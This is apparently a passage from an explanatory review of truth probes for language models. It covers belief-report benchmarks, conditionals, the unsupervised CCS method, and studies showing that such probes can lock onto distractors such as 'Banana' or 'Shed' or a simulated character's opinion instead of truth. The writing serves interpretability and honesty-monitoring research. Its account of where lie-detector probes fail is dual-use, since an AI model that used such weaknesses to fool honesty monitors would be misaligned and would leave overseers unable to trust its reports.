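Studies of models' outputs give some idea of which sentences would be hard, though a wrong answer doesn't show that the internal signal is missing. Older inference research compared verbs like "know", whose clause must be true, with verbs like "hope", whose clause need not be. Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021), in *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality*, trained models on these verbs and, separately, on inferences with "and", "or" and "not", then tested them on combinations of the two. For example, "Jo knows that Ann and Bob left" implies that Bob left, but "Jo knows that Ann or Bob left" does not.

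BERT, a 2018 language model, was right at least 99% of the time on three of the four combinations of verb type and whether the conclusion followed from the inner clause. On the fourth, where the verb was like "know" but the conclusion did not follow from the clause, it was right 0.4% of the time. It must have been answering from the verb alone. This shortcut is the opposite of reading only the inner clause, and each can give nearly perfect accuracy on some selection of sentences.

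For current chat models, the main source is *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024). Its published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, describes a benchmark of 13,000 questions and covers 24 models. One task gives the model the statement "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true. When X was false, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% for GPT-4o, and from over 90% to 14.4% for DeepSeek R1.

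These models answer as if the question were about X, much as a probe that reads only the inner clause would. But they may interpret the report correctly and still tend not to confirm a user's mistake. The preprint's results somewhat favor this explanation, since accuracy was 80.7% on tasks about other people's beliefs and 54.4% on first-person ones. A model that couldn't separate a clause from a report about it should do poorly on both kinds of task.

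The choice of verb also matters a lot. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) repeats the "I believe" task on ten models with 18 expressions, including "I was told that", "I am certain that" and "I don't think that". Averaged over the models, accuracy on factual claims was up to 50 points higher than on false ones with some verbs and 14 points lower with others. With negated verbs, the gap nearly disappeared or changed sign. A model that tends to confirm reports that fit the facts would probably do this, because "I don't believe that Paris is in Australia" is a sensible thing to say. The models' answers show the same reversal that probes trained on affirmative statements show on statements with "not".

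Even "thinks" may hint at whether its clause is true. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open-weight models, found that both the models and human participants leaned towards attributing a false belief to a character when the question used "thinks". This may be because people tend to say "John thinks it's raining" when they doubt that it is. A probe that gave "Anna thinks that A" a lower truth score than A might be picking up this hint, which would be reasonable.

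### Conditionals

In the textbook reading, "If A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. This makes conditionals a sharper test than "and" or "or" of whether a probe merely adds up the truth of the parts:

| A | B | If A then B | Number of true parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true | true | true | 2 |
| true | false | false | 1 |
| false | true | true | 1 |
| false | false | true | 0 |

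Making A true can make the sentence false, so the number of true parts no longer indicates whether the whole sentence is true. If the three true combinations are equally common, a probe that counts true parts has an AUROC of 0.5. The AUROC is 0.83 for a probe that tracks only B and 0.17 for one that tracks only A. To rank all the sentences correctly, a probe's score has to be higher when B is true and lower when A is true.

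Ordinary speakers don't follow the truth table for "if A, then B". "If Paris is in Italy, then Dortmund is in Germany" is true by the table, but many people would call it odd or irrelevant, and some would call it false. A model trained on ordinary text may well depart from the table too. People most readily accept the two rows where A is true. In those rows the sentence is true exactly when B is, so a probe that reads only B gets both right. Testing whether a probe takes A into account requires the rows where A is false, and their labels are disputed. There seem to be no truth-probe studies of conditionals, perhaps partly for this reason.

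Conditionals with "were" and "would" don't follow the truth table, since they describe what would happen in a situation known not to be real. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2023) tested whether models that accept an unreal supposition drop it when the next sentence returns to the real world. Most barely did. A supposition about vegetarians made "cabbages" more likely whether or not the next sentence returned to reality, so the models were mainly following associations between words. GPT-3 did somewhat better. These models are old, and in later experiments with hypothetical contexts, Steele and colleagues found a router that selected between the supposed and the real color, which word association can't easily explain. This shows that some small models can keep a supposition separate from the facts, but not that a truth probe would distinguish the two.

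## Can logical consistency find or test a truth probe?

Logical consistency can reveal a bad truth probe without labelled statements, but it can't identify a good one, because many properties besides truth are just as consistent. A probe is consistent if it gives compatible scores to logically related statements. For example, it should not rate both a statement and its negation as probably true. Researchers have used this requirement to train and check probes.

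### Contrast-Consistent Search

Labels are a problem for anyone who wants to probe a model about things people don't know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, CCS, has five steps:

1. Turn each yes/no question into a contrast pair, which is two texts that give opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
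2. Run both texts through the model and save the activation at the last token of each.
3. Normalise the activations by centring those for "Yes" and those for "No" separately. Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be the final word.
4. Fit a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability, using a loss that contains no labels.
5. To answer a question, average the probability of the "Yes" text and one minus the probability of the "No" text.

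If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the two texts in a pair, the loss for that pair is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the confidence term, a probe could achieve this by giving every text a probability of 0.5.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
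| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows have the same loss, so training doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues count whichever labelling is more accurate, so a CCS probe can't score below 50%. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the probe's probabilities are not degrees of belief, and the table shows why. If a model were 60% sure of an answer, a probe that reported 0.6 and 0.4 could still lower its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01.

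Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, its accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. On GPT-J, the only one of the five that processes text strictly from left to right as the Llama models do, CCS reached 61.7%. The statements in each pair differed in an answer word such as "positive" or "negative", so these results don't show how well CCS works when the difference is the word "not".

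### Why truth satisfies the loss

The equation with t_G and t_P suggests that CCS should work on negated sentences. Take a statement and its negation, and let *c* be +1 if the core proposition is true and −1 if it is false. After normalisation, the activations are

affirmative: *c*(t_G + t_P)  and  negated: *c*(−t_G + t_P).

The two activations sum to 2*c*·t_P, and their difference is 2*c*·t_G. For the two probabilities to sum to 1, the probe's direction must give the summed activations a score of zero, so it must be perpendicular to t_P. For the probabilities to be far apart, the direction must have a component along t_G. A probe with a low loss therefore doesn't use the signal that makes probes trained on affirmative statements reverse on negated ones, and training it requires no labels. This follows from the equation, not from a measurement, but it fits the earlier finding that CCS was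 usually right on held-out topics when half the sentences were negated.

Schouten and colleagues tightened the condition in a variant called Contrast-Consistent Reflection, which requires the two activations to be mirror images of each other in the probe's boundary. CCS requires only that they lie equally far from the boundary, on opposite sides. Under the equation, a boundary perpendicular to t_G meets the stricter condition exactly if t_G and t_P are perpendicular to each other. In their experiments, training converged more reliably than with CCS, and the probes otherwise behaved much the same.

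The weakness is that real activations contain many signals besides t_G and t_P, and any of them that takes opposite signs in the two members of a pair satisfies the loss as well as truth does.

### Low loss without truth

Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30b with contrast pairs of plain sentences, using their negated statements about scientific facts and companies. Linear probes at layers 52, 56 and 60 reached a loss of 0.002 to 0.004, about what a probe would get by scoring every pair 0.95 and 0.05, but their accuracy was 53% to 56%. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, the short version of the paper, reports accuracies of 50% to 57% across all the variations they tried, where 50% is the lowest possible score.

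Probes with a hidden layer of 100 neurons reached a low loss at two of the three layers simply by giving affirmative sentences high scores and negated ones low scores. The scores for each pair are then consistent and confident, but the probe labels every affirmative statement true, and half of them are false. Normalisation was supposed to prevent this, but it equalises only the mean and spread of the two groups. For example, one number in the activation could be −1 or 1 equally often in affirmative sentences, while in negated sentences it is 0.5 four times out of five and −2 otherwise. Both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, but a non-linear probe can still learn that 0.5 means "negated".

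A linear probe can't sort the sentences completely in this way, because its average score before the conversion to a probability is the same for both groups. But there were only 550 pairs about companies, and each activation has several thousand entries, so a linear probe can probably give opposite scores to the members of almost every training pair, whichever member it calls true. A low loss on so few pairs is therefore weak evidence that the probe tracks truth. Using late layers may also have hurt the probe, as it may have hurt the supervised probes.

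Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any yes/no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. The probe sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for questions with the property, and does the reverse for the others. Both terms of the loss are then zero, and the averaged prediction equals the property. They also proved that for any CCS probe and any chosen set of answers, there is another probe with exactly the same loss that gives those answers.

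The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training finds them, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. For a linear probe to work this way, the activations must contain the XOR of the property and the answer given in the text. The experiments with "Alice:" and "Bob:" found XORs of this sort in LLaMA-2-13B, although they are a strange thing for a model to represent.

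### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what training finds in practice, mainly in DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B. Their contrast pairs called each film review positive in one version and negative in the other. They compared CCS with two methods that ignore consistency, principal component analysis of the differences within pairs and k-means clustering of those differences into two groups.

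In one experiment, a randomly chosen half of the prompts ended with the word "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". All three methods fell to chance at telling whether the reviews were positive. Principal component analysis and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead. The result for CCS depended on its random starting weights, and in many of the 50 runs it separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

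Such prompts are unrealistic, so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural distraction. Before the answer, they added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again chosen at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly at predicting whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes might instead have tracked whether Alice's word matched the answer word, which would give the same result. Doan and colleagues later found a similar signal in other models, for whether two polarities agree.

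In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it didn't include her view on the text in question. Almost half the CCS runs then predicted her wrong answer for texts about companies while doing well on other texts. Principal component analysis and k-means mostly gave the right answer.

Logistic regression with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews, but the search without labels found something more prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that normalisation removes the most salient difference within a pair, but the next most salient one need not be knowledge. Truth is more prominent in some models than in others. In an instruction-tuned version of Google's T5, the random words had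 less effect, and Alice's opinion had a clear effect only when the prompt repeated it several times.

The consistency requirement seems to contribute little. CCS and principal component analysis agreed on more answers than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. In Burns and colleagues' original experiments, the top principal component of the differences gave 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. Both methods will find t_G if most of the difference within a pair lies along it, but if something else accounts for more of the difference, nothing in either method favors truth.

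### Adding "and" and "or"

Burns and colleagues propose using "and" and "or" to determine which end of a CCS direction means "true", which negation alone can't determine. If two statements fall into different clusters, one is true and the other false. Joining them with "and" must give a false sentence, and joining them with "or" a true one, so the cluster containing the "and" sentence is the false one. This works only if the probe responds to the connective. A probe that only added up the truth of the parts would put both joined sentences in the same cluster, and the procedure would give no answer.

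An informal forum study tested CCS itself on compound sentences built from TruthfulQA answers. For example, it asked the model whether both of two candidate answers were correct. The study probed layer 40 of 80 in two 70B Llama models. The table compares the accuracy of CCS probes trained on single answers with that of untrained probes with random weights and of logistic regression trained with labels on the same kind of sentence as the test.

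| Model | Test sentences | CCS | Random probe | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B | single answers | 75.9% | 60.2% | 97.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | "and" | 74.8% | 58.4% | 97.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | "or" | 63.8% | 56.4% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | single answers | 75.9% | 65.4% | 97.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | "and" | 75.0% | 57.3% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | "or" | 61.0% | 55.1% | 96.9% |

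The probes transferred to "and" with almost no loss in accuracy, but on "or" they were only slightly better than random weights. The author suspects that the models sometimes read "or" as "exactly one". In Llama 2, CCS did worse when trained on compound sentences, reaching only 61.7% on "and" even though the test sentences were of the same type. This result fits better with CCS finding whatever is most prominent in its training texts than with it finding truth. The study is a forum post without peer review, its accuracies vary by several points between runs, and some Llama 3 figures are averages of only six runs.

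The post also proposes adding a term to the loss that penalises the gap between the score for "A and B" and the product of the scores for A and B. For probabilities, the two are equal only if A and B are independent, and two answers to the same question usually aren't. But CCS pushes its scores towards 0 and 1, and for those values the product matches the truth table for "and". The original loss doesn't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood, but the new term would penalise the falsehood probe. If A is true and B is false, a falsehood probe gives 0 to A, 1 to B and 1 to "A and B", but the product of the scores for A and B is 0. The post doesn't test the idea.

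### Checking a finished probe

Consistency can also serve as a test of a probe that someone has trained in another way, with labels or without. If the probe's scores are probabilities of truth, they have to meet at least two conditions:

- P(not A) = 1 − P(A).
- P(A and B) is no greater than P(A) and no greater than P(B).

Here is an invented example that breaks both.

| Statement | Score |
| --- | --- |
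| A: The city of Paris is in France. | 0.9 |
| not A: The city of Paris is not in France. | 0.4 |
| B: The city of Dortmund is in Germany. | 0.6 |
| A and B | 0.7 |

The scores for A (0.9) and its negation (0.4) add up to 1.3, and "A and B" (0.7) scores higher than B (0.6), although it can't be true unless B is. If these scores were prices for bets that pay 1 when the statement is true, someone trading at those prices could lose money whether or not A and B were true. Buying bets on both A and its negation would cost 1.3 and always pay back 1. Selling a bet on B for 0.6 to buy one on "A and B" for 0.7 would lose at least 0.1, because the bet on "A and B" pays only when the one on B does.

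With a cut-off of 0.5, this probe nevertheless classifies all four statements correctly. Small violations can occur when the scores are badly scaled but the verdicts are correct. A violation is more serious when A and "not A" fall on the same side of the cut-off, because one of the two verdicts must then be wrong. If this happens in a share *s* of the pairs, the probe's error rate over those statements is at least *s*/2. Calculating this bound requires no labels. In the worked example of a reversal, a probe trained on affirmative statements gave positive scores to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and negative scores to both sentences about Australia. Its *s* is 1, so at least half its verdicts are wrong.

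The condition on "and" can catch a probe that just adds up the scores of the parts. Suppose such a probe gives a raw score of 1 to a true statement and −1 to a false one. A sentence that joins one of each with "and" scores 0, which is a probability of 0.5. This violates the condition because the false part alone has a probability of only 0.27. An additive probe can still pass the test if its scores also drop by a fixed amount after "and". For example, a drop of 2 would lower the joined sentence's probability to 0.12.

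These tests only work on the probe's raw scores. The last step of CCS averages a statement's score with one minus the score of its negation, so the averaged scores of a statement and its negation always add up to 1, whatever the probe does.

### Consistency with the surrounding text

Schouten and colleagues studied a different kind of consistency, between a probe's score for a statement and the sentences before it. They tested Llama 2 7B and 13B and the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-7B. Each prompt gave a premise and then a hypothesis, each marked "correct" or "incorrect". One dataset consists of school science questions, with facts relevant to the answer as premises. The other consists of descriptions of pictures that the model can't see, such as "Four children are playing in some water" followed by "The children are wet".

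They compared the hypothesis's score after an affirmed premise, after a negated premise ("… is incorrect"), and with no premise. The table gives average scores for hypotheses that the premise supports, using logistic-regression probes on Llama2-7b, each at the layer where it was most accurate.

| Dataset | Training texts | Layer | Premise affirmed | Premise negated | No premise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
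| Science | without premises | 16 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Science | with premises | 18 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Pictures | without premises | 15 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Pictures | with premises | 21 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

Affirming a premise raised the scores, as it should, even for probes that had never trained on texts with premises. Denying the premise reversed most of this rise for the science questions but little of it for the pictures, where the probe trained without premises gave a higher score after a denial than after an affirmation. If a description of children playing in water is incorrect, there is little reason left to think that the children are wet, and the model has no other information about the picture that could override the denial. These probes seem to respond largely to whether the premise and the hypothesis are about the same things, much as t_P might respond to the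 association between a city and a country.

Schouten and colleagues also measured how much irrelevant text changed the scores. They replaced the premise with an unrelated one or with random characters, then divided the resulting change in the score by the change the real premise had caused. This ratio averaged between 0.90 and 1.11 for the two probes in the table that were trained without premises, so irrelevant text changed their scores about as much as relevant text did. Training with premises lowered the averages to between 0.52 and 0.72.

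It is less clear what a model should do when a text denies a premise that the model already represents as true. It could follow the text, in which case the denial should not raise the score of a hypothesis that the premise supports. Or it could rely on its existing representation of the premise, in which case affirming and denying the premise should have the same effect. Schouten and colleagues measure departures from each policy separately, since no probe that responds to premises can follow both perfectly. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version leaned further towards following the text than the base version did. The larger Llama 2 model was not consistently better than the smaller one on these measures. At every layer where a probe judged hypotheses better than chance, its score depended partly on the premises.

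They also shifted the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" along a probe's direction in layers 8 to 14 of Llama2-13b, then scored the hypothesis along the same direction. Scores fell for hypotheses that the premise supports and rose for those it contradicts. Leakage of the added direction into later tokens would have lowered both, so it can't alone explain the rise. The effect was at most about ten percentage points, and it was smaller for logistic-regression directions than for mass-mean ones. It is still some evidence that models use these directions when they work out what follows from a text.

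### Consistent scores for something else

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a probe could satisfy every rule of probability and still might not be tracking truth. The chance that a sentence is true and has a given property, plus the chance that it is false or lacks that property, is always 1. They conclude that a probe for "true and commonly believed" could satisfy all of these rules.

The example of "true and commonly believed" is weaker than the conclusion. CCS compares the scores of a sentence and its negation. If a sentence is true but few people believe it, neither the sentence nor its negation is both true and commonly believed, so a probe for that property would score both low and the loss would penalise it. The probe would avoid this penalty only on data where every truth is common knowledge, though the usual statements about cities come close to that. "Commonly believed" is harder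 to rule out, since it flips under negation as truth does.

In a related prediction, Farquhar and colleagues expect methods that add further constraints to avoid trivial distractions like "Banana" and "Shed", but not the beliefs of people whom a model simulates. A person's beliefs are roughly consistent, and keeping track of what different political groups or cultures believe would help a model predict internet text. Burns has suggested that there may be few such belief-like features, so researchers could list them all and identify the one that represents the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because models can represent a great many features.

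This prediction may not hold for every added constraint, but it does mean that consistency checks need to be combined with another kind of check. The experiments with Alice provide one. Someone with a finished probe can insert a character's opinion into the prompts at random and measure whether the probe's scores follow the character or the facts.
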